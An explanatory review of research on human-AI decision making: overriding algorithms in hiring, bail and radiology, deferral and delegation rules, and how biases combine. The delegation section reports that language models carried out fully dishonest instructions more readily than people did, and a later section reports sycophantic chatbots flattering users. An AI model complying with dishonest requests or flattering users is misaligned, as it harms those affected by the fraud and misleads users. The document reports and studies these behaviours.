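In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that began using an online test to hire for a simple service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the colour but could hire anyone they chose. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

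The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. That matters in this job because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. After a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer, so the colours contained useful information and at least some managers acted on it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-scoring applicant while a higher-scoring one went without a job. Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens were passed over for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have produced six, the maximum, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

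Managers who overruled the hiring test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants, and found that a rate of overruling one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter. Locations where managers often overruled the test also gained much less from adopting it. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have ended up with better workers.

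The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow only because every green had turned the job down looks like one who overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and the 4% difference is too noisy to be strong evidence.

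Among the 62,427 workers whose output per hour was recorded, output was no higher under managers who made more exceptions. This suggests that managers were not accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but weaker evidence for taking the decision away from managers. The study did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and no firm in it had to hire strictly by colour. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that the result may not extend to skilled or team-based work, where an interview can reveal more.

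### Judges who depart from a risk score

Bail judges have a better case for discretion, because they see facts about a defendant that the algorithm doesn't use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. An algorithm scored these risks and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

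These decisions are hard to evaluate because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court or commit a crime, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. The bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that, within a shift, the court assigns cases to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to 100%. They estimated that if the court released everybody, 14.7% would miss court or be rearrested. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would do at any given release rate.

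They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency didn't affect the comparison. A judge who wants to release more people but ranks them by risk as the algorithm does will do as well as the algorithm. A judge does worse only by releasing riskier people than the algorithm would.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

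That last estimate is less certain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were rearrested. If the rate would have been 14.7% had everyone been released, the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%, which would mean the judges detained the safer defendants. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one point. If the true figure were two points higher, the detained defendants would have had a rate of about 20%, which would mean the judges detained the riskier ones. The standard error on the 69% is 14 points, compared with 6 on the 90%.

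The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. This seems to reflect skill rather than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for noise). To find out what these judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants, so the more skilled judges didn't do better by overriding it less.

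The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the specific warnings court staff had noted in the file. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant committed a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, but experience, politics and legal training made no clear difference.

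These contrasts are only suggestive, partly because the more skilled group is loosely defined. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse still counts as more skilled.

The software still influenced judges when they had the last word. At the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention, their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a release that goes wrong may be easier to defend if the software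 recommended it.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Field records show that people override badly, but they rarely show what those people were thinking. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding out by controlling what each person saw. They paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Some readings came with an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with both and some with neither. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

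In one study, an AI image classifier published in 2019 was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although seeing the clinical history did. They did move their estimates towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when its predictions were very confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about and got worse on cases they had been confident about.

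Someone who combined evidence correctly would never make worse decisions, on average, after seeing more of it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI also estimates 80%. If the two judgments rested on separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both rest on the same shadow in the image, the AI has added nothing, the right answer is still 80%, and a radiologist who treats the two as independent will be far too sure.

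Suppose the AI has detected something the radiologist missed and gives this patient a 10% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. Combining the two assessments correctly gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight takes the square root of its odds, 1 to 3, and ends up at 4 to 3, or 57%. They still diagnose pneumonia, but 57% is closer to the right answer than the 80% they started with. Underweighting can't make the AI's advice harmful by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction but stops too soon. Agarwal and colleagues show that the harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own, which can push the radiologist past the right answer.

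The two errors can also partly cancel. If a radiologist gives the AI's evidence half weight, two readings of 80% combine to 89% instead of 94%. So a hospital that taught its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, might make their diagnoses worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can unlearn both errors, it is best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

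### When is discretion worth having?

The strongest argument for giving people the last word is that they have information the software lacks. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history made diagnoses more accurate, and the AI had no access to it. Nurses may also have such information. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses in four hospital units to rate, on a five-point scale, how worried they were that a patient would deteriorate. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, worry predicted deterioration within the next 24 hours. A model that works only from the electronic record may miss what the nurse has noticed.

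But people don't always use private information well. The less skilled judges had much the same files as the skilled ones and made worse decisions with them. The advantage may not last, either. Agarwal and colleagues explain that logistics and privacy law make it hard to train AI on clinical histories, but both can change. Once AI can use the histories, radiologists will lose that part of their advantage. A nurse's unease at a patient's bedside will probably be harder to turn into data.

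Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a less accurate arrangement may still be better if people prevent rare but terrible errors. In one example from the off-switch game, it was still worth asking a supervisor who was right less often than a robot that always acted.

That is a reason to measure the harm before assuming that people reduce it. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Most judges also did not trade accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them produced smaller gaps than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants of equal risk, and these judges tended to be the more accurate ones.

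Bail is an unusually easy case, though, because the law gives the judge a single aim. At sentencing, a judge may have several aims, and an algorithm that predicts only reoffending leaves the others out. A judge who overrides it may be making a mistake or serving one of the other aims, and comparing reoffending rates doesn't show which. In some settings, the law also requires a human decision. The choice is then between a human with AI and a human without it, so the relevant measure is the gain over humans alone.

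Since some people override well, an organisation could give the last word only to them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a similar policy for hiring, with tighter limits on managers who make many exceptions. But the people who override well are hard to identify. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of such judges much more accurately than they could tell which judges they were.

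A bank would find this even harder. If an officer overrides the model on 15 loans and is right on ten, that is weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 15% of the time. And when he refuses an applicant, the bank can't find out whether that person would have repaid. The bank could copy the court by assigning applications to officers at random and comparing strict officers with lenient ones, but it would need many officers and would have to wait years for the loans to be repaid.

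## What happens when the AI leads or assigns the work?

If an AI system chooses which cases a person decides, the person no longer has to judge when to overrule it, but the result depends on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to people on the same task. Participants identified what was in 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible answers for each. The AI was an image classifier called GoogLeNet Inception v3, now long out of date. In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people online and paid them 5 cents for each correct answer. Some worked alone. Others could press a button to hand an image to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but never seeing its answers.

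For the rest, the AI delegated. It estimated the probability that its best answer to each image was right. If the estimate was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI passed the image to the human.

| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Human may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI may delegate to the human | 87.0% |

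The difference between 74.0% and 71.7% could easily be chance. A participant who delegated every time would have scored 77%, which is higher than the average for people who could delegate. When the AI delegated, only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, although many of the people were much less accurate than the AI.

People had more to gain from delegating than the AI did. If each image had gone to a side that classified it correctly whenever there was one, the score would have been 89.9%, about 18 points above people working alone and 13 points above the AI alone. Delegating raised people's score by two points and the AI's by ten.

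### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues tested whether a better rule for delegating would help. They recruited another 453 people and asked them to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. Another group was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for a final group the software did this automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13% to about 34% with either form of the rule. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, which is about what the AI scores alone.

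Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what they know. Average certainty rose with accuracy on images that at least 70% of people got right, but barely changed with accuracy on harder ones. On the researchers' fitted line, average certainty was about 2.8 for an image that 20% of people got right and about 2.9 for one that 60% got right.

People still had some idea of their own limits. Participants who chose when to delegate were right on 43% of the images they kept and rated 1 for certainty, and on 87% of those they kept and rated 4. Fügener and colleagues say that people weren't reluctant to use the AI, but one of their observations suggests otherwise. When a low rating triggered delegation automatically, people reported higher certainty however hard the image was, possibly so that they could keep it.

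In a 2021 follow-up with 289 people, feedback made no difference to delegation: people delegated about 12% of images whether or not they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each one. Accuracy in both groups was only about 54%, and Fügener and colleagues note that other researchers also found poorer work on the same recruitment platform during the pandemic. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

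Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87% afterwards, using people who had classified all 100 images without an AI. They worked out what each pair would have scored if the person had answered only the images that the AI passed on. People who saw only hard images might get tired of them or take more care, so the real result could differ from 87%.

### Learning to defer

The AI in this experiment used one threshold for every person and every image. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that learn from data which cases a model should decide and which it should pass to an expert. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, cite papers on it going back to 2018. In its simplest form, it works like this:

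1. The system estimates the probability *e*A that its own answer to the case will be wrong.
2. It estimates the probability *e*H that the expert's answer will be wrong, using past cases of the same kind that the expert decided.
3. It multiplies each probability by *L*, the cost of a mistake, and adds *c*, the cost of the expert's time, to the expert's side.
4. It passes the case on if *L*·*e*H + *c* is less than *L*·*e*A.

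For example, suppose a wrong decision on a loan costs the bank $2,000 on average, and the officer's time costs $60 per file.

| Applicant | Model's chance of error | Officer's chance of error | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the officer decides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just back from parental leave | 30% | 12% | $600 | $300 | Officer |
| Salaried, with a long credit record | 5% | 4% | $100 | $140 | Model |
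| Owner of a new kind of business | 30% | 35% | $600 | $760 | Model |

The officer is slightly less likely than the model to err on the salaried applicant, but at these costs the difference would have to be at least three percentage points to justify paying for his time. The model's confidence is as low for the business owner as for the parent, so a rule based only on that confidence would send both to the officer. However, he understands parental leave but not this kind of business, so sending him the business owner's file would cost $60 and make the decision worse.

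The method depends on both estimates staying accurate. Suppose the officer retires, and his replacement gets 32% of the parental-leave cases wrong. The system keeps sending them to the replacement because its records are still those of the old officer. Each case now costs $700 ($640 in expected mistakes and $60 in time), whereas the model would have cost $600. The bank was saving $300 on each of these cases and now loses $100. It should have stopped sending them once the officer's error rate passed 27%, but it can't know the new rate without new records of who was right.

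An error in the model's confidence is harder to discover. Suppose an applicant earns her living through an app that didn't exist when the bank trained the model. The model estimates its chance of error at 5%, but the true chance is 40%. It therefore keeps the file, at an expected cost of $800. The officer would have had a 15% chance of error and an expected cost of $360, but he never sees the file. If the model only advised him, he might notice something odd.

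To test an AI on cases unlike those in its training data, Fügener and colleagues blurred the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people working alone scored 48%. Delegation by the AI still helped. With a threshold of 0.5, the pairs scored about 63%, and with almost any other threshold they also did better than either the AI or the people alone. So the AI's confidence scores still separated better answers from worse ones, even on images it often got wrong. That's encouraging, but blurred photographs are obviously difficult, and the dangerous cases are those, like the app worker's, where the AI is highly confident in a wrong answer.

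### Why the most accurate delegate may not be the best

Suppose the human decides what to delegate, and the AI then acts without anyone reviewing its choice. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that building the most accurate AI possible can be a mistake when the human can't tell some cases apart.

One of their examples is an AI shopping agent, where the right action is the highest price the user should pay for an item. The user knows her own needs but not the market, and the agent knows the market but not all of her needs. Put in these terms, their worked example has four situations that she can tell apart and four market states that the agent can tell apart, with all sixteen combinations equally likely. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen price limit and the right one.

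| Her situation | Right limit in market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Her average loss | Loss with the most accurate agent | Loss with the best delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The most accurate agent sets its limit at the average of each market's column. If she uses it for everything, the average loss is 202, slightly lower than her own 204. The average loss falls to 54.5 if she keeps situation 3, where she knows the answer is always 40, and hands over the other three.

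But the agent's limits still account for situation 3, although she never uses the agent there. In market 4 it sets a limit of 10 because it averages four numbers, one of which is the 40 from situation 3, but the right answer is 0 in every case she hands over. If the designer leaves situation 3 out of the averages, the agent sets the limit at 0 and the pair's average loss drops to 5.3. This redesigned agent would have an average loss of 268 if it handled every situation, so it is worse than the original when working alone but much better for the cases she delegates.

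Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, because the designer has to choose which set of situations to build for. With 30 situations, there are over a billion possible sets. A natural shortcut is to release an agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. This often worked quite well in their simulations, but it can settle on a design that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

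The model assumes that the user knows, for each situation, whether she or the agent does better on average. People who couldn't tell which photographs they would get wrong may not know this either, and handing over the wrong situation does more harm when the delegate is specialised. If the shopper wrongly hands over situation 3, her loss there is 1,049 with the best delegate and 590 with the most accurate agent. The specialised design still does better overall until she makes this mistake in about 43% of situation 3 cases.

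### Does a language model know when to involve a person?

Learning to defer requires records of the expert's past decisions. A language model that starts work with a stranger has no such records and must judge from the situation. Li and colleagues tested four models under this condition. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair succeeded when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model chose which. It could move its own figure or let the person move, with or without suggesting a direction.

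The researchers first had each model solve 50 mazes alone, with ten turns for each. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ solved all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 98%, and Command R, an older model, solved 22%. Then came 480 games with people, in which the person's route was two steps shorter than the model's, two steps longer, or the same length. This is how often each model gave the first move to the person:

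| Model | Person's route longer | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Averaged over all three conditions, Command R gave the person 42.5% of first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol gave 27.5%. Measuring collaboration by how often the AI involved the person would therefore favor Command R, even though it couldn't solve the maze and didn't involve the person when it mattered.

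Whenever a model gave the person the first move, it also suggested a direction. This was reasonable in this maze because the model saw the whole map and the person saw only the area around their figure. It also means the person contributed a better starting position but no knowledge. The bank's problem is harder because its officer is valuable for knowing things the software doesn't. The four human players were also co-authors of the paper, so Li and colleagues present their results as a description of these games, not as an estimate of how people in general would play.

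### Adviser, coach or delegate

Even if an AI makes good decisions on its own, people may not let it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and they took turns to propose trades. Everyone played three games and had a different kind of AI help in each:

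- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move after the player had drafted it.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played all three roles, and players could decline its help on any turn. In simulations, groups of only these AI agents gained 59.5% of the maximum possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study.

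When players were asked which role they would choose for another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. But only the delegate seemed to help. Groups with access to it captured 8.4 percentage points more of the possible surplus than the earlier study's groups without AI. The gain was 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

The delegate's advantage is far from certain. The uncorrected *p*-value is 0.033, but it rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Also, the groups without AI came from the earlier study, so Zhu and colleagues didn't assign people at random to play with or without AI.

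They attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of the coach's users changed an offer after hearing its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first choice 96% of the time.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers in adviser games as in delegate games, and the joint gain per trade was similar (3.20 against 3.29). Offers that people made without AI differed more, with a joint gain of 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved everybody else's trades, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to bargain without AI in the delegate games. Time may also matter,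 because the AI took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left users of the adviser and the coach less time to think.

People seem to delegate more to an AI than to another person. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. The AI could write, edit and choose images, but only a human could submit the finished advertisement. People with an AI partner delegated 17% more work and produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. Among the human-AI teams, those that delegated more produced better text and more similar advertisements, but not better images. Ju and Aral didn't randomise how much people delegated, so other differences between the teams could explain these last patterns.

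### Delegating dishonesty

Ju and Aral expected people to delegate more to an AI than to a person because they don't have to worry about overburdening it or owing it a favour. People may also find it easier to ask an AI than a person to do something dishonest.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. The way in which people gave their instructions made a difference. Imagine a loan broker who earns a commission on every approval and uses software to fill in application forms. He might instruct it in any of these ways:

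- He writes an explicit rule, such as "add $5,000 to every applicant's income". He has to spell out the lie.
- He chooses the examples from which the software learns, and picks forms by a colleague who always rounds incomes up. This is *supervised learning*.
- He sets a broad goal, such as "maximise approvals", and leaves the method to the software.

Köbis and colleagues found that people asked for more cheating when they could give a machine training examples or broad goals instead of telling it what to do. This was true whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the effect can't come only from dishonest people choosing to use machines.

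Köbis and colleagues also had people give instructions in ordinary language to large language models and to human agents. Here the requests weren't always more dishonest when the agent was a machine. The agents differed more in their compliance, with machines far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

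A clerk can refuse to falsify a form, so a business that replaces the clerk with software may lose a check that it never listed as part of the job. A broker who gives the software a broad goal can also avoid noticing what he has asked for, so there may be no point at which anyone decides to cheat.

### When the AI manages people

In the reverse arrangement, an AI assigns work and people carry it out. At the bank, the software that sends an officer to collect payslips acts as his manager for those fifteen minutes. Its success depends on whether he follows the instruction, how well he does the task, and whether he puts up with the job.

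Fügener and colleagues suggest that an AI that keeps the easy images and passes on the hard ones would act more like an assistant than a boss, freeing people from routine work and leaving them the interesting part. They also admit that people would lose control over what they work on. Their experiment can't settle this, because nobody in it received assignments from the AI. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Hemmer and colleagues in which people had more confidence in their own abilities when an AI assigned them tasks that suited their skills. This gives the optimistic view some support, though greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

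In the maze game, the AI did tell people where to go, and they could override its suggestions. But the players shared its goal and had helped to design the study. An employee may think an instruction is unfair or know why it won't work, and neither situation arises in a maze with one target. The results from Köbis and colleagues hint that human workers would refuse some dishonest orders that software would carry out, but humans gave those orders, and workers may treat an AI's orders differently.

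An AI manager also makes it harder to judge the people it manages, because it chooses their cases. Suppose the bank's software keeps 70 of 100 loans and judges 63 of them correctly, or 90%. It passes the 30 hardest to the officer, who judges 20 correctly, or 67%. The software would have got only 15 of those right, so the officer raises the total from 78 correct to 83. But his raw accuracy is much lower than the software's, and if the software used it to decide how much work to give him, it would take back the hard loans and make five more mistakes in every 100.

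## How do human and AI biases combine?

When the bank's software passes its hardest loans to the officer, he helps by getting some of them right where the software would be wrong. He can do this only while his errors differ from the software's. They may not differ for long, because he sees its output all day and the bank may retrain it on his decisions. The biases of the two sides can combine in four ways:

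- They cancel if they run in opposite directions.
- They add up if they run in the same direction and both affect the result.
- They pass from one side to the other if one learns from the other's output.
- They grow if each side keeps learning from the other and enlarges what it learns.

### When opposite biases help

An officer who values houses too high can offset a program that values them too low. In conversation, a biased AI may also help by making people think harder. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from politically neutral or partisan versions of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias than people with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when participants encountered opposing views.

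If partisan assistants helped only by cancelling out people's own biases, only assistants with opposing views should help. Lai and colleagues suggest that neutral AI may encourage automation bias because people engage less with what it tells them. Their participants, however, underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. A partisan assistant may also persuade people to adopt its views, since Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that biased language models can influence political decisions.

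Overconfidence in an AI can also offset a human error. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research by Vodrahalli, Zou and colleagues in which people benefited more from an AI whose stated confidence was higher than justified. This would make sense if people give advice too little weight, as the radiologists did. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist who gave the AI's evidence half its proper weight turned odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 3. If the AI instead reports odds of 1 to 81, the same half weight (a square root) gives the correct 1 to 9. But a colleague who gives the AI's odds full weight will be far too sure that the patient is healthy.

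### When biases add up

When a human and an AI are biased in the same direction, their joint bias depends on how their judgments are combined. In a weighted average, the joint bias lies between the two individual biases, so the pair is no more biased than its more biased member. If either side can reject someone, the biases add up.

Suppose 100 self-employed people apply for loans and all of them would repay. The model wrongly refuses 20 and passes the other 80 to the officer, who wrongly refuses 15% of them, or 12. Together they refuse 32, more than either would have refused alone. If the bank refused only the applicants whom both the model and the officer would turn down, and their mistakes were independent, it would wrongly refuse about three. But it would also approve more people who can't repay.

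Chatbots can add to a user's bias by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers are common across leading chatbots. Such answers can make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and can increase their trust in the chatbot and dependence on it. People also preferred the flattering AI, so if they choose their own assistants, they may well pick one that adds to their bias over one that would offset it.

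### When people take over an AI's bias

Biased advice can also affect people who showed no bias before they saw it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 jobs. In each trial, they had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers matched the four qualified résumés for quality and discarded any trial in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so every valid choice included either both White candidates or both candidates from the other group.

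The recommendations came from a simulated AI. Its moderate bias copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, or reversed them. Its severe bias recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. This is how often participants chose more White candidates than others:

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
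| Equal | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from them, but people resisted a little when the bias was severe. In some conditions, people who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted towards them.

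The design made following the AI easy. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing anyone worse. Each participant also saw biased recommendations on only two screens, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify and mitigate such biases. The experiment shows that its participants didn't, but nobody had asked them to look for bias. A recruiter who sees hundreds of recommendations might notice more, or might get used to them.

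In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Mostly dark cells meant illness for half of the participants, and mostly light cells meant illness for the other half. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, where it was always wrong. These samples were not ties, and people working alone found them fairly easy. In the second experiment, people working alone misclassified 6% of these samples, while people with the AI's advice misclassified 35%.

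Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off. People who had used it still misclassified 18% of the samples it had been wrong about, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. In the third experiment, the bias barely faded, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. About 81% of the participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

People who had used the AI may have been slow to resume careful checking, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells help distinguish these explanations, because they have no right answer and the AI had never labelled them. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't. That difference is small, but it was larger in the third experiment (3.7 against 2.7), and it suggests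 that people had learned something from the AI.

The same researchers found the effect again in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. After the AI was turned off, people who had received no warning made errors on about 19% of the affected samples in one experiment and 28% in another. In all of these experiments, people worked unaided immediately after working with the AI, so the results don't show whether the bias lasts until the next day.

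### Accepting only the advice that fits

People may not adopt all of an algorithm's biases equally. *Selective adherence* means following an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it when it doesn't. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) cites work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on this risk and contrasts it with automation bias.

Selective adherence can produce a biased result from an unbiased model. Suppose the bank's model makes 20 mistakes on 100 self-employed applicants, ten wrong refusals and ten wrong approvals. The officer thinks self-employed people are risky, so he accepts every refusal but checks every approval. He corrects eight of the ten wrong approvals, which leaves ten wrong refusals and two wrong approvals. His checking looks like a success because it reduces the mistakes from 20 to 12, but ten of the remaining 12 go against the applicant.

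The hiring experiment tested this idea fairly directly and found no such pattern. Participants associated White people with high status, both in a questionnaire and in an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures together. If they had adhered selectively, they would have followed the severe recommendations more often when these favoured White candidates for high-status jobs. They followed them about 90% of the time in that case, and about 91% of the time when they favoured the other group. Neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs helped predict their choices.

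In an exploratory analysis of people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that fitted the stereotype changed choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias that contradicted it changed them by 49%, the opposite of selective adherence. I give this little weight because Wilson and colleagues tested several such factors and treat them as leads for further research. But the experiment shows that selective adherence isn't automatic, even among people who hold the stereotype. These participants didn't act on the stereotype without an AI, and selective adherence may be more common among people who do.

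### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked how a small bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of the bias came from the first block of trials, where they gave that answer 57% of the time. The rate then fell to 52%, so people seemed to be correcting themselves with practice.

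The researchers then trained an image classifier on all 5,000 answers, including the early ones. On 300 new sets, half of them more sad, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the same classifier on other answers. Bias here is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" exceeds 50%:

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of the answers | Bias in the answers | Bias of the classifier |
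|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The bias grew only when the answers were noisy. Suppose an officer refuses 53 of every 100 applicants and nothing in their files predicts which ones. A model that refuses 53% of applicants at random will match his decisions about 50% of the time, while one that refuses everyone will match them 53% of the time. Training rewards matches, so the model learns to refuse everyone. When the files contain some information, the model uses it but still leans toward refusal if the information is weak. The classifier trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people were (66% against 63%) but five times as biased.

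Next, 50 new people judged faces with this classifier's help. Before they saw its answers, they had no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, on each of 300 trials, they judged a set of faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that trial, rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last.

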